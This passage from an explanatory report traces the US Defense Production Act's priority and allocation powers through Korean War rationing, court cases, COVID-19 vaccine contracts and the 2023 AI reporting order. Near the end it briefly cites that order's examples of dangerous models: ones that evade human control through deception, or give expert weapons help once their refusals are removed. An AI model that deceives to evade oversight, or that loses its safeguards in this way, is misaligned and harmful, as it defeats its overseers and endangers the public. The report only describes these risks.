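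A research firm could also be the supplier. Some AI developers own data centers, and a developer that had never rented out its chips could refuse a rated order for them under the own-use exception. If it had rented out a fifth of its capacity over the past two years, it would have to accept rated orders for about that share.

### Allocation and control of the civilian market

The allocation power, also in section 101, goes further than the priority power. A supplier must fill the government's rated order before other customers' orders, but under an allocation order the government can also decide how the supplier divides or uses what it has, including what it would otherwise sell to other customers.

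Commerce's rules, in the eCFR's *Allocation Actions*, provide for three types of allocation order:

- **Set-aside:** the firm must reserve materials, services or capacity for rated orders that haven't arrived yet.
- **Directive:** the firm must take certain actions or refrain from them.
- **Allotment:** Commerce fixes the maximum quantity that may go to a specific defense use.

A set-aside could make the cloud provider keep 3,000 chips free in case the military needed them, even if the chips sat idle. A directive could make the provider move chips from one purpose to another.

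Commerce's own rules allow it to issue allocation orders only if rated orders can't meet the defense need, or would cause a severe and prolonged disruption in normal supply. It must first prepare a plan that includes the expected effect on the civilian market. It must also spread the burden fairly among suppliers and set start and end dates.

A firm has fewer grounds for refusing an allocation order than for refusing a priority order. The allocation rules contain no exception for items the firm doesn't supply or for buyers who won't accept its regular terms. A firm that can't comply fully must explain why and do as much as it can.

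Congress added a further condition in section 101(b), which took its present form in 1953, as the Korean War was ending. The president may not use section 101 to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that:

- the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense
- defense needs can't otherwise be met without disrupting normal civilian distribution so much that it causes "appreciable hardship"

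The second part covers cases where filling military orders first would meet the military's needs but leave some civilian buyers with little or nothing. The government can then control distribution to spread the shortage among buyers.

Section 101(b) requires this finding only when the government controls the *general distribution* of a material. An agency that places one rated order with one supplier isn't doing that, so it doesn't need the finding. The Congressional Research Service describes the finding more broadly, as a condition for any use of Title I.

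Section 101(b) also mentions only materials. In 1991, Congress added services to the general allocation power and required a finding about "materials, services, and facilities" before the president uses a separate power over energy supplies, but it left section 101(b) unchanged. A president could therefore argue that he can control the general distribution of computing time, which is a service, without making the finding in section 101(b). That argument would be harder to make if he controlled sales of the chips themselves.

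The most recent example of the finding is the White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 101 of the Defense Production Act* (2026), in which President Trump found on July 30 that critical minerals recoverable from waste and finished goods met both parts of the test. A week later, BIS published a directive on tungsten scrap and "black mass", the shredded remains of lithium-ion batteries. For a year from August 27, 2026, sellers must direct all their monthly sales of these materials to American buyers, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Restricts Exports of Black Mass, Tungsten Waste and Scrap* (2026).

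BIS can grant exceptions, for example to a seller that would suffer unusual hardship or that sends the material abroad only for processing and brings it back. Applying for an exception doesn't suspend the restriction. A Canadian laboratory that studies battery recycling could lose its American supply of black mass, while a laboratory in the United States would face less competition for it, without either receiving a government order.

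### Moving a firm down the queue and ordering it to stop

A priority order can delay a firm's research without forbidding it. In the chip example, the developer wanted 8,000 chips for 30 days, or 240,000 chip-days. With 1,000 chips, it could complete 30,000 chip-days in that time. If it then got all 8,000 chips back, and the work divided evenly among them, it would finish the remaining 210,000 chip-days in about 26 days. It could also rent chips from another provider in the meantime.

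A 26-day delay could seriously harm a firm that was racing a competitor or running out of money, and further rated orders could prolong the delay. But the DPAS rules bar officials from ordering more than the government needs, so renting chips just to keep them from the developer would be a violation.

The priority power is a poor basis for an order to stop research altogether, because it puts one contract ahead of another, and a ban doesn't involve a contract to put first. The allocation power comes much closer to supporting such an order. Commerce's rules allow a directive to make a firm "stop or reduce production of an item" or to prohibit the use of selected services or facilities. Read literally, that could include a ban on using a data center for large training runs.

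The legality of such a ban would depend heavily on its purpose. Commerce's rules require that an allocation address a shortage, and halting research because officials thought it was dangerous would not do that. The developer could also argue that to "allocate" computing power means to distribute it among uses, not to leave it idle. The government could reply that Congress let the president allocate "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he thinks necessary. In February 2026, Rozenshtein called the allocation power largely untested, so it is hard to predict which argument would win.

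The government would have a much stronger case in a real shortage. If the military urgently needed more computing power than rated orders could supply, Commerce could direct cloud providers to divert chips from training runs to defense work. It would have to spread the burden among the providers, but a developer that depended on those chips might have to stop its research until the directive expired.

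## Priority orders in the Korean War and the Cold War

The government first used the priority and allocation powers on a large scale to manage a metal shortage. In September 1950 the Department of Commerce set up the National Production Authority (NPA) to divide scarce materials between rearmament and civilian industry. A laboratory that needed copper wire for a magnet now had to compete for it with tank and aircraft builders.

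### Rationing metal

The NPA relied partly on bans and caps. In December 1950 it announced a ban on copper in a long list of less essential products, starting in March 1951, with an exception for repair parts. *Washington Orders* (1952), in the trade journal *Plating*, reported a looser rule for cadmium, a metal used in plating. From March 1952 a firm could use cadmium for any purpose, up to 70 percent of its average monthly use in an earlier base period. Some uses, including electrical connectors for aircraft, had no limit.

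Firms obtained ratings much as they do now, through a defense contract or official authorization, which then came from the NPA. In February 1952 the NPA added a program symbol, DO-Z3, for metalworking equipment needed to expand industry.

Ratings alone can't solve a severe shortage. Suppose steel mills can deliver 100 tons and agencies have put ratings on orders for 130. The ratings put all 130 tons ahead of civilian orders, but 30 tons of rated orders will still go unfilled.

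The Controlled Materials Plan, an early use of the allocation power, began in July 1951 and dealt with this problem by allotting steel, copper and aluminum. Federal agencies estimated what their programs needed each quarter, and officials divided the expected supply among them. The agencies then allotted metal to their contractors, who passed part of their allotments to their own suppliers. If officials estimated the supply correctly, a firm with an allotment could expect to find a mill able to fill its order.

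### A quota for laboratories

Research laboratories didn't fit easily into this plan because many needed small amounts of metal for work outside any large defense program. At first they depended on emergency help from the NPA for a substantial share of their needs. Getting that help took time and delayed many projects, according to Physics Today's *NPA Priority Aid for Labs* (1951).

On June 26, 1951, Commerce announced Order M-71, which let technical and scientific laboratories certify their own orders for metal. In each quarter, a laboratory could obtain up to:

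- five tons of carbon steel
- half a ton of alloy steel other than stainless
- 300 pounds of stainless steel
- 500 pounds of copper and copper-alloy products
- 500 pounds of aluminum

A laboratory could also pass part of its quota to a supplier of Class A products under the plan. These were generally items made to order, for which the customer had to provide the metal allotment. If a laboratory wanted a vacuum chamber that required 200 pounds of stainless steel, it could allot that amount to the manufacturer and keep the remaining 100 pounds for other work that quarter. A laboratory that needed 400 pounds for a larger chamber could apply to the NPA for a special quota.

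Self-certification also gave laboratories some independence, because scientists could get metal within the limits without first persuading an official that a particular experiment deserved it. Officials had more influence over projects that needed a special quota, since they could refuse the extra metal, but the laboratory still chose the experiment.

### Why Truman could not seize the steel mills

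Truman's best-known confrontation with industry during the war also concerned steel, but he didn't use the Act. The steelworkers' union and the steel companies failed to agree on new contracts in late 1951, and the union called a nationwide strike for April 9, 1952. A few hours before the strike was due to begin, Truman ordered the secretary of commerce to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The secretary told the companies' presidents to manage the mills on the government's behalf. The companies obeyed under protest and sued.

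In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled the seizure of the steel mills unlawful. The president's authority had to come from a statute or the Constitution, and the Court found it in neither. The government conceded that it had not met the conditions of the two statutes that allowed seizures. One was section 201(b) of the Act, which government lawyers called "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis.

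The government relied instead on the president's constitutional powers as chief executive and commander in chief. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the court that taking private property to stop a labor dispute from halting production was a job for lawmakers. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected giving the president power to seize businesses in such disputes. Black added that even if earlier presidents had seized businesses without permission from Congress, Congress had not lost its exclusive power to make the laws.

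*Youngstown* still matters to research firms because the Act no longer provides for seizures, and an emergency alone does not authorize them. Congress could allow them again, since Justice Black accepted that it may authorize taking private property for public use.

The ruling is less helpful to a firm that objects to a broad use of the priority power. Truman claimed no statutory basis for the seizure, so the justices had no reason to decide how far section 101 reaches. A president who issued an unusual order under section 101 could say he was carrying out a law Congress had passed, and the dispute would then be about what that law means.

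### Ratings after the Korean War

When Congress let the requisition and price powers lapse in 1953, it also replaced the 1950 definition of national defense with a list of programs, ending with "directly related activity". General Leslie Bray, who coordinated the government's use of the Act, explained the history of that phrase in testimony printed in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Defense Priorities System* (1975). He said senators wanted to protect the president from pressure by every industry with some conceivable link to defense, but still let him direct materials to, for example, machinery for mining a critical resource.

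Much of the government's most advanced technology became eligible for ratings. Bray listed missiles and aircraft, the construction and operation of Atomic Energy Commission facilities, and some of NASA's requirements. The most urgent programs could get DX ratings. In April 1962 President John F. Kennedy gave the Apollo moon landing program the highest national priority, which carried a DX rating.

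Apollo and the missile programs involved a great deal of research and development, so the priority power affected how quickly research moved. The government generally obtained the development work through ordinary contracts, which companies wanted. The priority rating then helped them get parts and materials. A company developing a guidance system, for example, could get electronic parts ahead of a company with an unrated order.

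Most defense contracts carry ratings today. In *A DPA for the 21st Century*, Baker (2021) put the Department of Defense's use of Title I at more than 300,000 times a year. Use on this scale need not disturb the wider economy much, because defense takes a small share of most materials. Bray testified that rated orders made up 5.1 percent of steel shipments at the height of the Vietnam War in 1967–68. The share fell to 2.2 percent by 1972 and was about 2.7 percent at the end of 1974.

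Members of Congress still worried that agencies were stretching the definition. Senator William Proxmire, who chaired the 1975 hearing, complained about ratings on contracts with no direct or indirect connection to military production or construction. Bray acknowledged that officials had given priority to several projects outside the core programs, including a Voice of America transmitter in Greece in 1968 and, more recently, parts of the Alaskan oil pipeline. He also said that he had turned down many requests, and that a rating was not always necessary or appropriate for an eligible program.

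Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) found that some programs of vital national interest were delayed during the shortages of the 1970s because they weren't related to defense and so couldn't get priority ratings. The auditors recommended that Congress consider extending the powers to such programs. The definition of national defense limited the government's power to command a laboratory working on a purely civilian problem, but it could also keep the government from helping that laboratory get scarce equipment.

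### Late airliners and informal orders

The Vietnam War led to a dispute over whether a supplier needs a formal order before it can put military work first. Between 1965 and 1967, Eastern Air Lines contracted to buy nearly 100 jets from Douglas Aircraft for about half a billion dollars. Douglas, which merged into McDonnell Douglas in 1967, delivered 90 of them an average of about 80 days late. Eastern sued and won a judgment of about $24.6 million.

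McDonnell Douglas blamed the Vietnam War for its late airliner deliveries. Military aircraft and civilian airliners had carried DO ratings since the Korean War, so neither outranked the other. When civilian orders held up military ones, the Defense Department could ask the Commerce Department for a DX rating, which outranked DO, but approval took weeks. By the end of 1965 there were so many urgent orders that the military asked Commerce to remove the airliners' DO rating.

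The aviation industry objected and reached a compromise. Airliners kept their rating, but manufacturers would put particular military orders first when the military asked. In July 1966 the director of the Office of Emergency Planning, part of the president's executive office, approved the compromise in a letter. He also asked the secretary of commerce to issue directives where needed to guarantee military deliveries.

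The arrangement was voluntary in name, but officials told firms that if they resisted an informal request, they would get a formal directive. Pratt & Whitney, Douglas's only engine supplier, sped up military production partly to stop the government from removing the rating on its commercial orders. The president of Menasco, which made landing gear, testified that serving Douglas first would have been in his company's economic interest. He put military orders first because he believed the Act required it.

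The trial judge told the jury that only formal ratings and directives could excuse a delay. In *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation* (1976), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this was wrong. It ruled that the informal policy counted under two separate provisions:

- the contracts, which excused delays caused by "any act of government" or "governmental priorities"
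- section 707 of the Act, which protects people who comply with an order under it

The judges reasoned that Congress had granted the priority power broadly, without prescribing a form for its use. Courts had excused firms that complied with informal government demands in both world wars, and Congress had used similar wording in 1950. The judges also thought resistance would have been futile, because the officials behind the policy could have removed the airliners' rating or issued a directive at any time. If only formal orders gave protection, they added, suppliers would delay military work until the paperwork was perfect.

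The Fifth Circuit ordered a new trial, partly because of other errors, rather than deciding the case for McDonnell Douglas. The company would be excused only for delays that the government's policy had caused. Eastern blamed the delays on bad management at the company, and a new jury could have agreed for some or all of the aircraft.

The same reasoning could help a research firm. Suppose an official asks a contract laboratory to test military samples before a drug company's, and warns that a formal order will follow if the laboratory refuses. If the drug company later sues over the delay, the laboratory can argue that the request was effectively an order.

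That defense is riskier now than it was in 1976, because DPAS does not protect a supplier that moves an unrated order ahead of others. A customer could argue that the laboratory should have asked for a properly rated order. The laboratory could reply that the Fifth Circuit based its decision partly on the Act itself, which an agency's rules cannot override. Asking for the rating in writing would be safer.

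The case also suggests that counts of formal orders understate the government's influence, because a firm that gives way to the threat of a rated order may never receive one. In hearings on the original Act in 1950, the secretary of commerce described the compulsory powers as a "big stick" for inducing voluntary cooperation.

### Agent Orange and the cost of complying

The second dispute concerned a firm that had obeyed an order and later faced claims over the product, Agent Orange. The military used this defoliant in Vietnam to clear vegetation that could hide enemy troops. It was an equal mixture of two weedkillers, one of which could contain dioxin, a toxic by-product of manufacturing.

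The government bought Agent Orange from several chemical companies between 1964 and 1968. Hercules wanted all the business, according to Route Fifty's *Supreme Court rules agencies need not protect contractors* (1996). When the much smaller Wm. T. Thompson Company declined to bid, the government used the Act to require it to supply the defoliant. According to the Court of Claims in *Wm. T. Thompson Co. v. United States*, Thompson supplied 333,685 gallons under two contracts, about 2 percent of all the Agent Orange made for Vietnam. Thompson followed the government's formula exactly.

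Starting in 1979, veterans and their families sued the manufacturers over illnesses and birth defects that they attributed to dioxin. The companies settled for $180 million in May 1984, just as the trial was about to start. Hercules paid about $18.8 million and Thompson about $3.1 million. Thompson said it had also spent about $3 million on lawyers, which brought its total to roughly $18 per gallon supplied.

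The companies might have won at trial. Judges who reviewed the settlement thought the scientific evidence then available did not show that Agent Orange had caused the injuries. The companies also had the government contractor defense, which generally protects a company that followed detailed government specifications and knew no more than the government about the dangers. They later defeated the claims of nearly 300 people who had stayed out of the settlement. But in 1984 Thompson couldn't be sure of winning, because one judge had accepted its defense the year before and his successor had reversed the decision.

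Thompson and Hercules then sued the government to recover what they had spent. In *Hercules, Inc. et al. v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court rejected their claims by six votes to two. Their contracts contained no express promise to cover such costs, so the companies had to show that the government had made an implied one.

Both companies argued that the government had guaranteed the formula by dictating it. The justices agreed that a customer who supplies detailed specifications normally makes an implied guarantee that a contractor can do the job by following them, but held that this guarantee does not cover claims by third parties after the work is finished.

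Thompson had a further argument, which was that a government that forces a company to make something must have agreed to protect it from the consequences. It pointed out that officials had threatened it with penalties and knew more than it did about the hazards. The justices found no such agreement, for three main reasons:

- Federal law bars officials from committing money that Congress has not appropriated, so a contracting officer was unlikely to have made an open-ended promise to pay.
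- Congress had created detailed procedures for protecting certain contractors from such losses, which made an unwritten promise even less likely.
- Section 707 says that a person who complies with an order shall not be "held liable", but contains no promise that the government will pay if a court holds them liable anyway.

The companies' lawyer opened his argument in *Hercules, Incorporated v. United States* by calling the case one of "simple fairness", according to the transcript. The justices replied that they had no power to award money on that ground, and that the appeal to fairness was weaker because the injured veterans could not recover damages from the government either.

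The companies' loss did not settle whether section 707 gives a manufacturer a defense against claims by injured people. The judge who approved the 1984 settlement thought the section gives no such defense. The Department of Justice likewise argued in its *Brief for the United States* that the section protects a supplier only from customers whose orders the supplier displaces or delays. On that view, section 707 would give McDonnell Douglas a defense against Eastern but would not give Thompson one against the veterans.

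A research firm that receives a compulsory order for a risky product therefore has good reason to ask for written protection against later claims before it starts work. The firm may not get that protection, but after *Hercules* it would be unwise to assume that the order includes a promise to pay those claims.

### Whether the government directed research

None of these episodes shows the government using the Act to make an unwilling firm do research. Order M-71 supplied laboratories with metal. Ratings helped missile and space contractors complete work they had agreed to do, and the Eastern dispute was about the order in which factories built aircraft and parts.

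Thompson's case comes closest, because the company had declined the work and the government made it accept. But the case is weak support for the view that the government can make a firm supply something new. Thompson had made weedkillers containing the same two chemicals since the 1950s, and the government already had the formula, so the order required only manufacturing. Thompson also didn't ask the courts to decide whether the government had been entitled to compel it. It accepted that the contracts were binding and sued over the costs.

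The lack of precedent doesn't prove that the Act forbids an order to do research. Baker found surprisingly little litigation over the Act outside its foreign-investment provisions, and most of the leading cases date from the 1950s. The government may also have had little reason to issue such an order. It could pay willing scientists to do defense research, and it would have been hard to prove that a reluctant laboratory had failed on purpose.

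The Agent Orange orders also show how little the government may learn from a firm when it buys a product. In the mid-1960s Hercules changed its manufacturing process to eliminate dioxin, after a meeting of manufacturers that Dow Chemical had called. According to the Department of Justice, nobody told the government about the meeting. A priority order for the defoliant did not by itself require Hercules to report what it had learned. Officials could have tried to use the information power to find out, but they would have needed to know what to ask.

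## Priority orders to drug and device makers during COVID-19

Federal agencies described their use of the Act for medical needs during the COVID-19 pandemic as unprecedented, according to *COVID-19* (2021), a review by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO). By the end of March 2020, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had handed out most of the protective equipment in the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medical supplies. States were asking for millions more masks and gloves than American producers could supply.

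### Three executive orders in March 2020

In *Executive Order 13909*, dated March 18, 2020, President Trump found that the health and medical resources needed to respond to COVID-19, including protective equipment and ventilators, met both parts of the test in section 101(b). The section requires this finding before the government controls general distribution in the civilian market. The president delegated the priority and allocation powers over those resources to the secretary of HHS, who could identify further resources that met the test.

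HHS had held Title I powers over health resources since Obama's 2012 order. Trump made the new delegation "notwithstanding" that order, which seems to mean that HHS no longer needed Homeland Security to approve each program first. The pandemic counted as national defense under the existing definition, but a pending bill would give public health events more emphasis in that definition, according to the Congressional Research Service.

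Five days later, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 13910* (2020) gave HHS the Act's power against hoarding. Once the secretary designated a material as scarce, people could not stockpile more of it than they reasonably needed or buy it up to resell above market prices. The Justice Department later charged several people and in one case seized more than 100,000 face masks.

The same order gave HHS the information power, which it could use to learn, for example, how supplies were distributed around the country. The government had rarely used that power in medicine before. As of June 2020, Commerce officials said their only study of health and medical resources dated from 2011, according to GAO's *Defense Production Act* (2020).

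On March 27, Trump issued the last of the three orders, *Executive Order 13911* (Federal Register, 2020). It extended the priority, allocation and anti-hoarding powers to the Department of Homeland Security, whose Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) was buying supplies for the states. It also let Homeland Security and the Department of Health and Human Services finance new production and arrange voluntary agreements among competitors.

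### How General Motors came to make ventilators

Invoking the Act did not itself place any orders. On March 25, a week after the first executive order, the Congressional Research Service (2020) noted that the administration had not yet publicly directed any company under the Act. GAO's list of rated medical contracts begins with an order to 3M for N95 respirators dated March 26, although GAO could not verify every date.

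General Motors (GM) and Ventec Life Systems, a Seattle ventilator maker, had been working together voluntarily since March 20, according to Gardner Business Media's *GM Inks $490 Million Ventilator Contract Under Defense Production Act*. Trump complained that GM was moving slowly and asking too much. On March 27 he issued an order meant to force the company to produce ventilators, according to Fortune's *Trump issues order in effort to force General Motors to produce ventilators* (2020).

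HHS announced the rated contract 12 days later, on April 8. GM would supply 30,000 ventilators for $489.4 million by the end of August, with 6,132 due by June 1, according to CollisionWeek's *U.S. Announces Contract with General Motors for 30,000 Ventilators* (2020). GAO later listed the contract's initial value as $476.1 million.

The announced price works out to about $16,300 per ventilator. A distributor had charged the Department of Veterans Affairs $16,800 for the same device a year earlier, according to EV Design & Manufacturing. The trade magazine 24x7 noted that the total was about half the $1 billion in an earlier reported proposal, but that proposal was for up to 80,000 ventilators, or as little as $12,500 each. GM said it was not making a profit. The figures give little sign that using the Act got the government a bargain.

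Michigan Public (2020) reported that GM had already said it would mass-produce ventilators whether or not the government required it. The rating probably affected GM's suppliers more than GM, because they had to put GM's orders for parts ahead of unrated ones.

The contract also left open whether the government can make a company supply something new, because GM was willing to do the work. As a carmaker, GM might have been able to refuse under the exception for items a supplier doesn't supply.

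### Seventy-three ratings

By September 30, 2020, HHS had placed priority ratings on 19 medical supply contracts and FEMA on six. They were initially worth about $3.3 billion, including $2.3 billion for nine ventilator contracts. HHS later reduced two of the ventilator contracts because demand had fallen.

GAO's 2021 review also covered vaccines, treatments and tests, and counted 73 ratings by the end of September 2021:

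| Type of contract | March–December 2020 | January–September 2021 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Medical supplies, such as respirators and ventilators | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Vaccine supplies, such as syringes, vials and equipment | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Vaccines and treatments | 14 | 3 | 17 |
| Diagnostic tests | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Total | 58 | 15 | 73 |

This is a tiny share of all ratings. Federal agencies placed more than 2.5 million between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, according to GAO's later *Defense Production Act* review. However, one rated vaccine contract could lead to many more rated orders because the developer had to pass the rating on to its suppliers.

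FEMA also used the Act's allocation power in April 2020, when it issued an order to keep scarce protective equipment from going abroad. In August it extended an updated version to the end of the year. The administration also used the Act in April to make 3M send the United States 167 million respirators from its factories in China, according to the economist Bown (2022), in *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act*. The Act does not directly bind factories in China, but the government could put pressure on their American owner.

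### What a rating did for a vaccine developer

Operation Warp Speed, a joint program of HHS and the Department of Defense, paid companies to prepare to manufacture vaccines while still testing them. In several cases it added a priority rating after the company had agreed to the work. Moderna signed a $1.5 billion contract for 100 million doses on August 11, 2020, and an amendment on September 8 gave the contract a DO rating. Novavax and Johnson & Johnson received their ratings later that month, in amendments that added no money.

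A Navy captain who managed manufacturing for the program said a rating gave developers "head-of-the-line" privileges (*Defense Production Act is shot in the arm for Warp Speed's mission*, from the military's news service, DVIDS). He trained companies to pass the rating down their supply chains, if necessary to the maker of a custom screw for one machine. Companies developing treatments, including Eli Lilly and Regeneron, also had ratings.

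Vaccine makers needed filters, glass vials and disposable bags to line the tanks where they grow biological material. The government put priority ratings on contracts with some of the suppliers. One was a $32 million contract for Cytiva to expand its production of mixer bags, tanks and nutrients for growing cells.

Developers also needed factory time. Moderna had never manufactured a product commercially, so it hired Lonza to make the vaccine and Catalent to put it into vials. A rated order could put Moderna ahead of Catalent's unrated customers.

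The vaccine developers all had the same priority rating, DO, so none automatically ranked above another. When they wanted the same scarce supplies, officials helped decide who got them. The head of MilliporeSigma, a major supplier, described almost daily contact with "colonels and majors", the drug companies and their contract manufacturers.

In return for a priority rating, developers had to supply doses on agreed terms. They could use the rating only for US government orders. Moderna's price was $12.25 per dose, plus $3 if it received emergency authorization by January 31, 2021.

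The government also gained more insight into development or manufacturing at five of the developers than at Pfizer, partly because Pfizer's contract had no clause allowing a federal official to observe production in its plant. Such a clause gives the government some of what it could otherwise demand under the information power.

Pfizer refused to sign a rated contract in July 2020, when it agreed to sell the government 100 million doses for $1.95 billion. It had its own factories and would be paid only after its vaccine was approved or authorized and it delivered the doses. By December it was struggling to get supplies, perhaps because suppliers were filling its competitors' rated orders first, and its chief executive asked for help under the Act. The government included a DO rating in Pfizer's next contract, on December 22. In February 2021 the Biden administration extended the rating to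 filling pumps and filtration equipment.

### The Tepezza shortage

Horizon Therapeutics sold Tepezza, the only approved drug for thyroid eye disease, a rare condition that can threaten sight. Horizon had contracted for manufacturing time at Catalent's site in Bloomington, Indiana, according to Fierce Pharma.

On December 17, 2020, Horizon Therapeutics (2020) announced that Catalent had canceled manufacturing slots it had guaranteed for that month. Operation Warp Speed had used the Act to make Catalent put certain COVID-19 vaccine orders first. S&P Global identified the vaccine as Moderna's.

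Like the AI developer in the earlier chip example, Horizon hadn't received a government order itself. If Horizon had sued over the canceled slots, Catalent could have invoked section 707 as a defense.

Horizon stopped taking new patients for Tepezza on the day of the announcement. To make up for the lost slots, it developed a process that produced more vials per slot, but the process needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). On March 30, 2021, Horizon announced that it had the approval and would resume supplies in April. The relaunch began in mid-April, Horizon told investors, about four months after it stopped taking new patients.

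About 2,000 patients may have gone without the eye disease drug for more than four months, according to CIDRAP's *Eye disease drug to resupply after COVID-related disruption*. One of them, Vicki Grant of Minnesota, had received six of her eight planned doses. By late March her vision was blurring again and she had stopped driving on freeways.

The shortage also delayed two trials of Tepezza, one in people with chronic thyroid eye disease and one in people with systemic sclerosis, a disease that hardens the skin. In December 2020, Horizon moved the start of both trials to the second quarter of 2021, and in March 2021 it moved them again to the middle of the year. It also pushed back the expected results of the eye disease trial from early 2022 to the middle of 2022.

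Horizon's shares fell by as much as 10 percent after the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Horizon Falls as U.S. Vaccine Production Crunch Hits Drug Supply*. Tepezza alone had brought in $344 million in the last quarter of 2020. For the first quarter of 2021, Horizon Therapeutics (2021) reported company-wide net sales of only $342.4 million and a net loss of $123.4 million. The company later said the vaccine orders had hurt these results. It had also bought another drug developer, Viela Bio, in March, so the shortage may not explain the entire loss.

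Tepezza sales recovered quickly, reaching $453.3 million in the second quarter of 2021, according to Horizon Therapeutics, and $1.66 billion for the full year, about twice the 2020 total. Patients whose disease got worse while they waited probably suffered more of the lasting harm.

Nobody knows how many other contracts suppliers broke to fill rated orders. One vaccine manufacturer told GAO that priority ratings could reduce supplies for other lifesaving products, such as the seasonal flu vaccine.

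### Complaints from foreign vaccine makers

Vaccine makers abroad bought many of their supplies from American companies, but their orders had no priority rating. In April 2021 the head of the Serum Institute of India, which made the AstraZeneca vaccine, accused the Biden administration of an "export embargo". The heads of Biological E., CureVac and Novavax complained too, and French President Emmanuel Macron accused the United States of banning exports of vaccine ingredients.

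Bown notes that no export ban existed, and argues that the Act became a scapegoat for a worldwide shortage. The complaints still had some basis. If an American supplier can make 100 bags a month and has rated orders for all of them, a foreign customer gets none, even though exports are legal.

The government responded by sharing some supplies and removing some priority ratings. American officials began working with the European Commission in March 2021 and with India in April, and sent supplies to the Serum Institute and CureVac that spring. On June 4, the government removed the priority clauses from its contracts with AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi, none of which had an authorized COVID-19 vaccine in the United States. This left fewer rated customers ahead of foreign buyers, but Pfizer, Moderna and Johnson & Johnson kept their priority.

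### Staffing and coordination

HHS was poorly prepared to place rated orders. Only three of its 20 contracting officers had experience with the priority power, and the department had offered no formal training before the pandemic. During a large pandemic exercise in 2019, participants were unsure how to use the Act for medical shortages. HHS recommended clearer guidance but had not acted on the recommendation before COVID-19 arrived.

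FEMA's office for the Act had four full-time employees. It received 26 more from across the government, but many of them needed training.

Requests normally went through a joint HHS and FEMA office and a coordination group before reaching the White House Coronavirus Task Force. In urgent cases, the task force had one hour to object before a request was approved automatically. This sped up approval but left little time to work out which other customers' orders would be delayed.

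Rated orders sometimes competed for the same supplies. Early in the pandemic, more than 10 companies with rated contracts were trying to buy meltblown fabric, a material used in respirators and ventilators. Officials helped them find other suppliers and production methods. Agencies then began meeting to discuss such conflicts before they caused shortages. In one case, they considered whether rated orders of liquid oxygen for hospitals would leave enough for water treatment plants and rocket launches.

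The government also kept poor records. GAO found that the federal procurement database identified only four of the first 25 rated medical contracts as rated. In July 2021, the Office of Management and Budget set up a page to collect this information. A later GAO review found that agencies had acted on three of the four recommendations GAO made about the Act in 2020 and 2021. But it also reported that Department of Defense suppliers still did not always understand how to pass a rating on.

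### Whether the Act sped up supply

Companies with ratings generally thought the ratings helped. Most of the industry representatives who spoke to GAO said ratings had sped up deliveries, and vaccine manufacturers said ratings had kept their supplies steady. Bown partly credits rated contracts for America's early lead in vaccine production. By the end of February 2021, American plants had supplied the government with 55 million doses from Moderna and 48 million from Pfizer.

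This evidence is limited because GAO heard from a small number of companies, all of which had benefited from the ratings or from federal money. The contracts also came with large payments, so it is hard to separate the effect of the priority ratings from the effect of the funding.

Pfizer is a rough comparison. It won emergency authorization on December 11, 2020, before it had a rating, and by the end of February it had supplied almost as many doses as Moderna. A rating was therefore not essential for developing a vaccine or starting production. But Pfizer was a large company with its own factories, and it still eventually wanted a rating.

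Priority ratings didn't end the shortages, just as they hadn't for metal in the Korean War. In February 2021 GAO reported that vaccine companies were waiting four to 12 weeks for items that had typically shipped within a week before the pandemic. The ban on charging more for rated orders may have weakened suppliers' incentive to expand. Operation Warp Speed invested more than $18 billion in developing and buying vaccines but much less in expanding production of equipment and supplies, according to FreightWaves.

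In May 2021, the European Union overtook the United States in total vaccine doses produced, and India did so in June. By the end of the year, European plants had made more than 2.5 billion doses and American plants about 1 billion. Other problems contributed to the slower American production, including a four-month shutdown at a plant that made two of the vaccines, so these totals don't show that priority ratings held it back.

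The Act probably helped American vaccine orders get scarce supplies and factory time sooner. Some of those supplies and some of that factory time would otherwise have gone to other customers, such as Horizon and vaccine makers abroad.

### Who chose the research

The government influenced vaccine research mainly with money. Moderna's first contract, in April 2020, set milestones at which officials would decide whether to keep paying. Johnson & Johnson had been receiving funds for early studies since February. Both companies were developing their vaccines months before they had priority ratings. Merck and its partner IAVI received federal money for a vaccine but dropped the vaccine after a disappointing first trial.

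The government also negotiated when it wanted one company to make another's vaccine. In March 2021 Merck agreed to use its plants for Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, and the government paid Merck $269 million. The administration invoked the Act for this arrangement, but Merck was willing, so the deal is weak evidence that the government could have forced the company to take part.

The government mostly compelled suppliers and contract manufacturers, which had to change the order in which they served customers. Horizon could still choose which diseases to study, but for several months it didn't have enough Tepezza to start its trials.

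## The 2023 order that made AI developers report training runs

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI policy. In Section 4.2, he directed the secretary of commerce to use the Act to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report on their training, security and safety tests, and to require anyone with a very large cluster of AI chips to disclose it.

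During the pandemic, the government had mostly used the Act to get products sooner. Under Biden's order, it instead used the Act to require AI developers to report what they were building, in some cases before they had started.

The order cited the Defense Production Act as a whole. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which carried out section 4.2 of the order for the Commerce Department, later relied on the information power in section 705 of the Act. Critics disputed this reading of section 705.

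### Who had to report, and what

The first duty fell on companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a potential dual-use foundation model. Biden defined that as an AI model that:

- learned from broad data
- generally uses self-supervision, which means learning from the data itself, without labels added by people
- has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that include its weights
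- works across a wide range of contexts
- performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to do so

The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make or use weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from accessing these abilities. A chatbot that refused to discuss nerve agents could therefore be a dual-use foundation model if it would give expert help once someone removed the refusals.

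These companies had to report on:

- current and planned work related to training, developing or producing such models, including how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and who possessed the model's weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives

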